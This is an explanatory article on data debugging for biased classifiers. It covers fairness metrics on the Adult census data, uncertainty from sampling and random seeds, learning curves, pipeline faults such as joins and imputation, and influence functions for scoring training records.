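# Tracing classifier bias to training data: data debugging and training-data attribution

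## What it means to trace a classifier's bias to its training data

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks or bird photographs into species. It learns its rule from training data, which are past cases whose category someone has already recorded. When a classifier treats men and women, or young and old people, unequally, part of the cause often lies in those records. Data debugging is the work of finding the records or data-preparation steps behind such a fault, usually to repair them. Its main measuring tool is training-data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if an analyst removed, reweighted or altered particular training records.

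The field's standard example is a table of American incomes. UCI's *Adult* dataset (1996) holds 48,842 records from census data, each with 14 attributes (including age, education, occupation, marital status and sex) and a label for whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey and found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use them. Suppose an analyst trains a classifier on part of this table and finds that it predicts a high income for 25% of men and 6% of women. The analyst then wants to know which training records are responsible for the difference.

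### Measuring the gap

The analyst measures the inequality on held-out data, which are records from the same source that were not used in training. For Adult, the *uci census codebook* gives the usual split of 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records. The protected attribute here is sex. A protected attribute is a trait that law or ethics treats as an improper basis for unequal treatment. The gap is the difference between the groups on a fairness metric, and the choice of metric matters a good deal.

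An invented held-out set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 300 men and 100 women earn over 50,000 dollars. The classifier predicts a high income for 250 men and 60 women, and is correct for 195 of those men and 48 of those women. $A$ denotes sex ($m$ or $w$), $Y$ the true label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, with 1 meaning a high income, the favourable result.

| Metric | Formula | Men | Women | Result |
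|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w)$ | 250/1,000 = 0.25 | 60/1,000 = 0.06 | gap 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w)$ | 195/300 = 0.65 | 48/100 = 0.48 | gap 0.17 |
| Predictive parity | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=m) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=w)$ | 195/250 = 0.78 | 48/60 = 0.80 | gap −0.02 |
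| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$ | 840/1,000 = 0.84 | 936/1,000 = 0.936 | 0.84 (men) |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two older objections to it. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier wherever the groups' true rates differ. In the invented sample, a classifier that made no mistakes would still show a gap of 0.20. Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, so that people who do earn a high income have the same chance of a correct prediction whatever their sex. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement.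 Predictive parity requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often for both groups. In the sample, these rates are almost equal, though slightly higher for women.

The accuracy row shows the classifier doing worse on men, which is surprising but matches the real data. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression on Adult is right for 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women. In 1994 an income of 50,000 dollars was at the 89th percentile among women, so a model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman is nearly always right. An analyst who looked only at accuracy by sex would conclude that the classifier favours women.

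Using finer groups changes the measured bias again. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by combining an attribute with the label. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. An image classifier of that period reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in its worst group. Grouping the invented income sample the same way gives four groups, and accuracy is lowest for high-earning women, at 48%. Anyone searching for the responsible records therefore has to choose a metric and a set of groups first, and the records that drive one gap may contribute little to another.

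### The counterfactual question

Once the metric is fixed, the analyst asks what the gap would be if particular records had been left out of training, labeled differently, or given more or less weight. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ask this counterfactual question about a single prediction, whereas tracing a bias means asking it about the gap.

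Let $D$ be the training set, with records $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and let $F(D)$ be the gap, on fixed held-out data, of the classifier that results from training on $D$. The leave-one-out effect of record $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = F(D \setminus \{z_i\}) - F(D).$$

If the statistical parity gap is 0.190 with the record and 0.188 after retraining without it, the effect is −0.002. For a positive gap, a negative effect means removal brings the groups closer, unless it leaves a larger gap in the other direction. The definition extends to a set of records $S$ by removing all of them at once, and to relabelling or reweighting by changing the records and retraining.

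Most of the technical literature has worked with a narrower version. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, say that it usually studies how removing one training record changes the loss (a numerical measure of error) for one test case. They then asked 31 people with experience of developing models to debug two mock systems, a bird classifier and a credit scorer, with a tool that could show the effect of removing records, changing their labels or giving them more weight. Participants chose among these actions according to what they suspected had gone wrong, and no single action was a clear favourite. They had a statistically significant preference for seeing ten records together, the most the tool allowed, over seeing one. The sample is small, but this preference fits the problem of bias, where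 a single record out of 32,561 will seldom account for much.

The measured quantity can be something other than an error or a gap. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a set of records by how much more uncertain the model becomes about a query when those records are removed. The records that most affect this uncertainty are not necessarily the ones that most affect a gap between men and women, so the definition has to include the gap explicitly.

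The reverse question is which training data would produce a desired result. *Position* (2026) argues that fairness research has largely failed to answer this, and that practitioners measure bias after training and then try resampling or reweighting, without a theory for predicting which changes to the data would yield the model they want. Attribution is a partial substitute for such a theory because it can estimate the effects of data changes, but only for one dataset and one training procedure at a time.

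### Why exact answers cost so much

A record's leave-one-out effect can be computed directly from the definition by deleting the record, retraining the classifier, and measuring the gap again. Doing this for every record in the Adult training set requires 32,561 retrainings. These take about nine hours in total if each takes one second, which is tolerable, but more than three and a half years if each takes an hour.

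Deleting records one at a time can also fail to reveal their combined effect. If fifty near-identical records reinforce the same association, deleting any one leaves forty-nine that still do, so all fifty may score close to zero even though together they produce much of the gap. The gap is also a difference between proportions of people, so it doesn't change unless a deletion moves at least one held-out person across the classifier's threshold.

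The analyst therefore needs the effects of groups of records, but there are too many groups to retrain the classifier for each one. The Adult training set has 32,561 records, which form about 530 million pairs. Retraining once for each pair would take nearly seventeen years at one second per run. A set of $n$ records has $2^n$ subsets, and for $n = 32{,}561$ that number has 9,802 digits.

A cleverer search might avoid trying every subset, but theoretical results suggest that no fast method will always work. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies how to find the $k$ records whose joint removal changes a chosen quantity most, and notes that a variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In *Data Debugging is NP-hard for Classifiers Trained with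 SGD*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the more modest problem of deciding whether retraining on some subset of the training data would correct one misclassified test case. For linear classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which usually makes many small corrections to the model, they proved the problem NP-complete when the loss function and the number of model parameters are not fixed. With a linear loss function, the problem is easy. These are worst-case results, and a particular table of incomes may be much easier to search. Still, they explain why practical methods rely on estimates such as influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the effect of removing records without retraining.

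### Neighbouring questions with different answers

Several better-known tools also promise to explain a biased model, and an analyst can easily take their output for an answer about training data.

Feature attribution identifies the inputs that drive a prediction. The two most familiar packages are LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit of this approach with the example of an unmarried 34-year-old Black woman who has a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week. A model trained on the Adult dataset predicts that she has a low income, and a feature-attribution package identifies her sex and marital status as the main reasons. The developer learns which features the model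 relies on, but not why it came to rely on them.

Slice discovery looks for groups of held-out test cases on which the model does unusually badly, such as high-earning women under 40. The training records that cause these errors may describe quite different people. For example, the model may misclassify these women because it learnt from records of married men to treat being a husband as a sign of high income.

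Outlier detection looks for training records unlike the rest, and needs neither a classifier nor a gap. It works for typing errors and extreme values, but biased data are often regular. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) observe in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* that systematic errors are much harder to find than outliers because the data look self-consistent. If a bank had turned down almost every young applicant for ten years, the outliers in its files would be the few young applicants it accepted.

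### What "responsible" can mean

Attribution measures only the effect of removing records. When an analyst uses it to report that certain records are responsible for a gap, the finding is that removing them would shrink the gap, but readers may take it to mean that the records are wrong or that they record a real injustice.

In the Adult data, a record's effect on the gender gap does not show whether the record is wrong. Pradhan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to married people's records, which they say report household income, while Ding and colleagues treat the label as individual income. A husband's label may be wrong if it reflects the household's earnings, but it is right if he earned the money himself. A woman's low income may be recorded correctly and still be the result of an employer underpaying her. Retraining without a given record changes the gap by the same amount whatever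 the history behind it, because the training procedure receives the same numbers.

The field's terms do not always make clear what it means to trace bias to data. Pradhan and colleagues call a set of records a "root cause" of bias if retraining without it lowers the gap but does not push it below zero. They define the set's "causal responsibility" as the proportion by which the gap falls, so if removing the set takes the gap from 0.19 to 0.152, its responsibility is 20%. Both terms describe the effect of an intervention on the data. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that, at the absurd extreme, deleting the whole training set leaves a classifier that guesses at random and is perfectly unbiased, which does nothing to explain the original bias.

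An analyst needs a standard from outside the training set to call a record wrong, and depending on the standard, an accurate record of an unfair decision can count as an error. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which a ministry has refused to hire well-educated graduates because of their ancestry. They count those refusals as "bugs" because they assume that a fair decision would depend on education alone. The labels accurately record what the ministry did, but they are bad guidance for future hiring. For their Adult experiment, they trained a classifier on 2,000 men and took its predictions as the truth. In a sample of 500 men and 500 women, they counted as bugs the 218 labels that disagreed with those predictions. This is a reasonable way to build a test for a debugging method, but it does not establish that the survey misreported 218 incomes. Ordinary classifiers err on roughly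 15% of Adult records, so many of the disagreements may only reflect the difficulty of predicting income.

A model can also make mistakes when every label is correct. Zhang and colleagues give three such cases: a model too simple for the true pattern, a region of cases that the training data barely cover, and a model so flexible that it fits noise. Their method flags records in all three cases, though none of those records is a true error. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation (2026)* notes that attribution methods estimate each record's influence on a prediction but were not designed specifically to handle biased labels. To determine whether an influential record reflects an error or injustice, an analyst has to find out how the data were produced, using survey documentation, the people who assigned the labels, or a second source for the same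 facts.

### The steps of a diagnosis

In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Choose the metric and the groups, and confirm on held-out data that the gap is real.
2. Score the training records, singly or in sets, by their estimated effect on the gap.
3. Describe the high-scoring records in terms a person can check, such as "married men in federal jobs".
4. Remove or change those records, retrain, and compare the new gap with the estimate.
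5. Repeat with new random seeds, other data splits and other kinds of model, and measure the result on a confirmation set, held-out data that played no part in the scoring or in the choice of findings.
6. Investigate where the records came from, then decide whether to remove, reweight or relabel them, collect more data, or leave the data alone.

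## Confirming the gap and finding what kind of data problem lies behind it

An attribution method will rank the training records for any gap, and the ranking looks just as orderly when the gap arose by chance. The analyst therefore needs to do two checks first, both of which take less work than scoring the records. One is how much the gap would change with other test subjects or another training run, and the other is whether a problem affects a whole group. Deleting individual records doesn't fix group-wide problems such as too few records, features that predict the group's outcomes poorly, or a filter that removed half the group before training.

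### How uncertain the gap is

Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the 400 high earners in one group of held-out people and 70% of the 50 in another. The equal opportunity gap is 0.10. Each rate is a proportion with variance $p(1-p)/n$, and for separate groups the variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{400} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} = \sqrt{0.0004 + 0.0042} \approx 0.068$$

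The 95% interval is $0.10 \pm 1.96 \times 0.068$, or about −0.03 to 0.23. The test results are compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the one measured. The smaller group supplies 91% of the variance, so testing more people from the larger group would hardly narrow the interval. If the smaller group had 96 high earners and the rates stayed the same, the interval would just exclude zero.

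The uncertainty in a gap depends on how many people the metric counts, which can be far fewer than the test set holds. In the invented income sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the statistical parity gap of 0.19 has an interval of 0.16 to 0.22. The equal opportunity gap of 0.17 counts only the 400 high earners, so its interval is wider, from 0.06 to 0.28. Real data can be even less conclusive. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 80% of the 32,561 Adult records and tested it on the rest. It missed 38.8% of high-earning men, plus or minus 2.6 points, and 44.8% of high-earning women, plus or minus 6.4. The difference is 6.0 points, but combining the two intervals gives a margin of 6.9, so a test set of about 6,500 people was too small to distinguish this much-studied gap from zero on this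 metric.

The formula above is unreliable when counts are small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for statistical parity only if both the group and everyone else have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions. Below that, the paper switches to a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a flat prior, draws many plausible pairs of rates given the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. The smaller group in the first example has only 15 missed high earners, so the second method would apply, and it gives a range for the gap of about −0.02 to 0.24. Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the group size below which no result could count as evidence. If a classifier refuses 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show a disadvantage. Thirty-five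 people picked at random would all be refused about one time in forty.

The *meval* toolbox (2025) can attach a confidence interval to each metric for every subgroup. For simple rates, it uses the Wilson formula, a correction suited to small samples. For other metrics, it can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test subjects with replacement and recomputes the metric each time. An analyst who tests forty subgroups at the 5% level should still expect about two false alarms.

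None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels in the held-out data. In a breast-imaging case, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports a true positive rate of 0.898 for one subgroup when the classification threshold was set using clean validation labels, and 0.518 when it was set using biased ones.

### What changes when only the random seed changes

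Bootstrapping the test subjects does not retrain the classifier. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) deliberately holds each method's learned parameters fixed across its 5,000 resamples, so its intervals exclude any variation from retraining. That suits an audit of one deployed model. Tracing a gap to training data requires accounting for that variation, because the same data can produce a different gap when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training records.

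Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested those two choices separately. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on 2018 Californian census records from a newer version of the Adult income task. Each run made 300 passes (epochs) over the data, with the records reshuffled for every pass. They did three sets of 50 runs each, varying both the starting weights and the record order in the first set, only the weights in the second, and only the order in the third. They measured the gap as average odds, the mean of the group differences in true positive and false positive rates.

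Changing the order alone made the gap vary as much as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing the weights alone had little effect. Across epochs, the gaps in two runs with the same order but different starting weights had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for two runs with the same weights but different orders. The figures were similar for an employment task and a task of detecting smiles in celebrity photographs. Overall performance stayed comparatively steady.

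The gap depended mainly on the latest updates. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and trained each on the same further sequence of records, the gaps converged within about one epoch. They could also control the gap by changing which records came last in an epoch, while keeping the records themselves the same. Ending with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as well as standard bias-mitigation methods, and ending with a ratio of one to three widened it. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups. The share of them whose prediction changed at some point after epoch 100 was nearly twice that of any other group.

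A gap from one run may therefore depend heavily on the order of the records, and an analyst could wrongly attribute it to their contents. Ganesh and colleagues propose a check for neural networks that takes little compute. The gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs (the largest difference between the cumulative curves was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.712). Measuring the gap at 50 late epochs of one run can therefore replace training the model 50 times. They used the same data split throughout, so this check misses variation from the choice of training records. That variation matters for logistic regression, because the order of the records makes essentially no difference to the solution if training runs to completion.

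Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the records instead. For each of ten train/test splits they drew 101 bootstrap copies of the training set and trained a model on each. They then measured self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about a given person. If $B_0$ models predict the unfavourable outcome and $B_1$ the favourable one, with $B = B_0 + B_1$, then

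$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

A split of 60 to 41 gives 0.51, barely better than tossing a coin for each model. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7 with random forests, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. Most people in Adult scored above 0.9, though predictions were less stable for men than for women.

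Cooper and colleagues then had the models vote and withheld a prediction wherever self-consistency fell below 0.75. Gaps in error rates on most benchmarks shrank to a few percentage points without any fairness method, and they concluded that many published findings of unfairness result from the arbitrary choice of a single model. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The voting models are scored only on the people they classify, and in Adult the withheld cases had an error rate near 40%, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out people who are hard to classify. In New York mortgage data, the gap in false negatives between Hispanic and other applicants rose from 0.7 points for individual models to 1.1 with simple voting, and to 2.2 when each voter was itself an ensemble.

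Adult was one of two exceptions to Cooper and colleagues' general result. The gap in false negative rates between men and women averaged 6.3 points for single models and 4.1 after voting, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. The single-model rates, 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, look incompatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women were missed. But the two sets roughly match if Cooper and colleagues divided by everyone in the group. About 30% of men and 10% of women earn over 50,000 dollars, so Chen and colleagues' rates equal 11.6% of all men and 4.5% of all women. The 6.3-point gap is stable, but on that reading it exists mainly because a larger share of men are high earners, so it is not an equal opportunity gap, which would compare miss rates among high earners only.

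Later work shows how much the problem depends on the setting. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2024) found that combining neural networks improved performance on face and medical images more for some groups than for others, so averaging does not reliably remove a gap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) built 78 similarly accurate risk-scoring models for released prisoners in Catalonia. Two models chosen at random agreed on 91% of the test cases, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. These models could differ less than the bootstrapped ones because they shared a training set and the same constraints on how risk factors could affect the score.

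Variation between seeds remains a problem in much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recogniser with six seeds. Their measurement also applies to classifiers, although their model transcribes speech. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. On recordings like those used in training, the same six models differed by only 0.04 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Increasing the training audio from 460 to 960 hours and making it more diverse reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

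An analyst can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. For a gap averaged over $K$ runs and measured on the same held-out people,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx s^2_{\text{people}} + \frac{s^2_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

In the invented income sample, sampling alone gives the equal opportunity gap a standard error of 0.057. If the gap also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the total standard error would be 0.064 for one run and 0.058 for the average of ten. A precise estimate therefore needs both a large test set, to reduce sampling error, and several runs, to account for variation between seeds.

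Even a finished model can give different answers on different hardware, but this matters less. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. Moving a four-billion-parameter language model from double to strict single precision changed none of its 204,204 decisions. Running a larger model in a compressed eight-bit format, which can also round its weights, cut its statistical parity gap by sex on an employment task from 0.0567 to 0.0417, below a tolerance of 0.05. But at the thresholds fixed in advance, whenever a pass-or-fail verdict changed, the gap's sampling interval already contained the tolerance, so an analyst who had computed the interval would have known not to rely on the verdict.

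### Separating bias, variance and noise

A stable gap can still have several causes, and Chen and colleagues offer a way to separate them for whole groups. Imagine training the same algorithm on many training sets of the same size. For any one person, the optimal prediction is the likelier outcome given the features, and the main prediction is the majority vote of all those trained models. Three quantities follow:

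- Noise is the chance that the person's actual outcome differs from the optimal prediction.
- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise. This is the statistical sense of the word, a systematic error by the model, and has nothing directly to do with unfair treatment.
- Variance is the share of models that depart from the majority.

If a person's features imply a 70% chance of a high income and 80% of the models predict a high income, then noise is 0.30, bias is 0 and variance is 0.20. A randomly chosen model is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$. This is less than the sum of noise, bias and variance because a dissenting model is sometimes right by chance. The decomposition corrects for this by multiplying the noise by $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, which gives $0.18 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.38$. Where the majority prediction is wrong, dissenting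 models reduce the error, so variance is subtracted.

Averaging the weighted terms over everyone in group $a$ gives the group's expected error $\overline{\gamma}_a$, and subtracting one group from the other gives the expected gap $\overline{\Gamma}$:

$$\overline{\gamma}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a, \qquad \overline{\Gamma} = |\Delta N + \Delta B + \Delta V|.$$

Here $\Delta N$ is one group's average weighted noise minus the other's, and $\Delta B$ and $\Delta V$ are the same differences for bias and variance.

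The three differences call for different repairs. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few records for a flexible model, so more records should help. A difference in bias means the model is too simple for one group's pattern, as when a straight line fits men's incomes well and women's badly. A difference in noise means the available features predict outcomes better for one group than for the other. Chen and colleagues prove that in this last case, a model can't bring the expected gap to zero without new information or worse-than-optimal predictions for at least one group. Many fairness methods accept the less accurate predictions.

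The method applies to fairness measures based on error rates, such as equal opportunity, but not to statistical parity, which doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. It also treats the recorded labels as true, so it can't detect consistent prejudice in them. Random mistakes in labels increase the noise, whereas consistent prejudice changes what counts as the optimal prediction. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their scope, and detecting it takes other methods.

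### Learning curves for each group

Variance is the easiest of the three to estimate, by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate directly when there are many features. Chen and colleagues therefore plot each group's error against the size of the training set and fit the curve

$$\overline{\gamma}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training records from the group. The first term shrinks as records accumulate, at a speed set by $\beta_a$. The floor $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, made up of noise and whatever bias the model cannot shed. In practice an analyst trains on random subsets of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 records, repeats each size many times with new splits, and always measures both groups on held-out people.

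| What the curves look like | Likely source of the gap | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The worse-served group's error is still falling and the gap is narrowing | Variance | More records from that group |
| Both curves are flat, and a more flexible model lowers the worse-served group's floor | Bias | A different model |
| Both curves are flat at different levels under every model | Noise | Better features, and a check of the labels |

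The gap between the curves does not necessarily shrink steadily as the training set grows. Two curves of this form can cross twice, so the gap may close, reopen and change sign. Two or three training-set sizes are too few to judge how it behaves.

On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues averaged 50 trials at each training-set size. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the random forest trained on 80% of the data. For false positive rates, the extrapolated gap is about 0.08, which is where it already was. More census records of the same kind would therefore narrow the false negative gap somewhat but leave the false positive gap unchanged.

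The remainder may be noise. A nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. These estimates are rough, because a second method gave ranges for men and women that overlapped and both started at 0.1%. Grouping people by occupation was more useful. Among executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the rates were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers. If so, dividing managers into finer job categories could help.

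In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the lowest error, so group size alone could not explain the differences in error between groups. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and larger training sets seemed unlikely to reduce it. They recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

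In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted star ratings from 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% concerned books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's, but the fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. When they held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books dropped well below the error for men's. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the gap. The floors are hard to believe, since they imply that enough reviews would let a model predict ratings to within about 0.03 of a star. Chen and colleagues' own simulations show that a floor is hard to estimate from a limited range of training-set sizes, so the slope of the curve within that range is more trustworthy than the floor.

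### Faults in the data pipeline

All of this takes the training table as given. That table is usually produced by code that combines source files, discards some rows and fills in missing values, and any of these steps can remove or distort one group's records more than another's. Attribution is poor at finding these problems because it can score only the rows that reach the model. If a step has deleted most high-earning women, none of the deleted records will appear in the ranking.

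Filters are the simplest case. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) argues that dropping or altering rows with missing values, as many software libraries do by default, can bias the sample and so affect fairness. In the Adult dataset, dropping every training record with an unknown value removes 2,399 people, or 7.4%, which is harmless only if those people resemble the rest.

Joins delete rows less visibly. A join matches the rows of two tables, and the most common kind drops any row without a match. If a lender joins loan applications to a credit-history file, young people and recent immigrants are the most likely to be dropped, because they are the most likely to have no credit history. Imputation, which fills a missing value with an estimate, keeps the row but can make it inaccurate. Suppose a survey is missing the working hours of some women who work 20 hours a week, and the pipeline fills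 in the overall average of 40. The training table then shows these women working full time for part-time pay, and the model learns to expect lower pay for a woman's full-time job than for a man's.

Even routine label balancing can change the proportions of groups in the data. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that random undersampling by label may have undesired effects on fairness. In the Adult dataset, men are 67% of the records, and 30% of men have high incomes, against 10% of women. A sample of 1,000 with these proportions has 234 high earners and 766 low earners. Randomly cutting the low earners to 234, without using sex as a criterion, leaves about 344 men and 124 women, so women fall from 33% of the records to 26%.

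The order of the steps also matters. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) compared different orders of three steps: mitigating bias, removing maliciously planted records, and removing duplicates. On COMPAS, mitigating bias first gave a less fair result than mitigating it last. The other two steps remove records, so running them after mitigation can undo the balance it created.

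The analyst can catch most of these faults by tabulating the records by group and label before and after each step and checking whether any share changes. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes mlinspect, a library that automates this check. It identifies the sequence of operations in a Python program, adds code to track how each one changes the distribution of sensitive groups, and can follow individual rows from one operation to the next. If a step changes a share, the analyst can test its effect by changing the step, retraining and measuring the gap again. *FairPrep* (2019) is a framework for such comparisons that includes the choice of cleaning and imputation methods in the evaluation. Counting rows will not reveal bad imputation, so the analyst also needs to compare the imputed values with the observed ones within each group.

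### When to go on to individual records

Record-level attribution is worth its cost when four conditions hold:

1. The 95% interval for the gap, computed over held-out people, excludes zero, or excludes whatever tolerance a law or policy allows.
2. The gap keeps its direction and most of its size over about ten training runs with new seeds and over several data splits. Ten is a rule of thumb: the number of runs that Ginjala and colleagues calculated for reliable comparisons ranged from one to 94, depending on the metric and the size of difference sought.
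3. Counts and values by group show no unexplained change at any step of the pipeline.
4. For a gap in error rates, the difference remains where the learning curves flatten, and neither a more flexible model nor the available extra features remove it. For statistical parity, the first three conditions have to suffice.

If the first condition fails because a group is small, the gap has been neither proven nor ruled out. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such a group as unresolved, then collecting more data or pooling it with similar groups. Where harm is suspected, it suggests using other evidence, including the features the procedure uses and documented practice. If the gap changes sign from seed to seed, the training procedure needs fixing, and record scores would add more randomness because they can also change with the seed. If there is a broken join or a shortage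 of records, the analyst should fix it and measure the gap again before scoring records. Otherwise, the scores would describe a training set that is about to be replaced.

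## Scoring records with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how removing a training record would change a classifier, without retraining it for each record. Starting from the trained model, they calculate how its parameters would shift if the record counted slightly less in training, then extrapolate linearly to full removal. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern classifiers and showed how to compute it for models with many parameters.

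### From one record to the gap

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on record $z$. Training picks the values $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta)$. The gradient $g_k = \nabla \ell(z_k,\hat\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss on record $k$ rises fastest. The Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Koh and Liang's derivation then runs as follows:

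1. Give record $k$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta)$. Call the new best parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z_k,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Write $\delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and expand both terms around the old parameters: $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon g_k + \left(H + \epsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z_k,\hat\theta)\right)\delta \approx 0$. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimised $R$. The term containing $\epsilon\delta$ is negligible because both factors are tiny. That leaves $H\delta \approx -\epsilon g_k$.
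4. Solve for $\delta$ and divide by $\epsilon$:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} g_k.$$

In the average, each record has weight $1/n$, so removing record $k$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_k$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the gap on held-out data for a model with parameters $\theta$. By the chain rule, the leave-one-out effect of the record is approximately

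$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla G(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_k.$$

The sign has the same meaning as it does for the exact effect, but many papers and software packages report the effect of adding weight to a record instead of removing it, which reverses the sign. An analyst who confuses the two will delete the records that were keeping the gap small.

In logistic regression, $g_k$ is large for records that the model predicts badly, so mislabelled people and merely unusual people can both get high scores. The factor $H^{-1}$ accounts for the other records, giving a record more influence if it shifts the parameters in a direction that few others constrain. Koh and Liang showed why this factor matters with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, although many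 of the harmful images were actually 7s.

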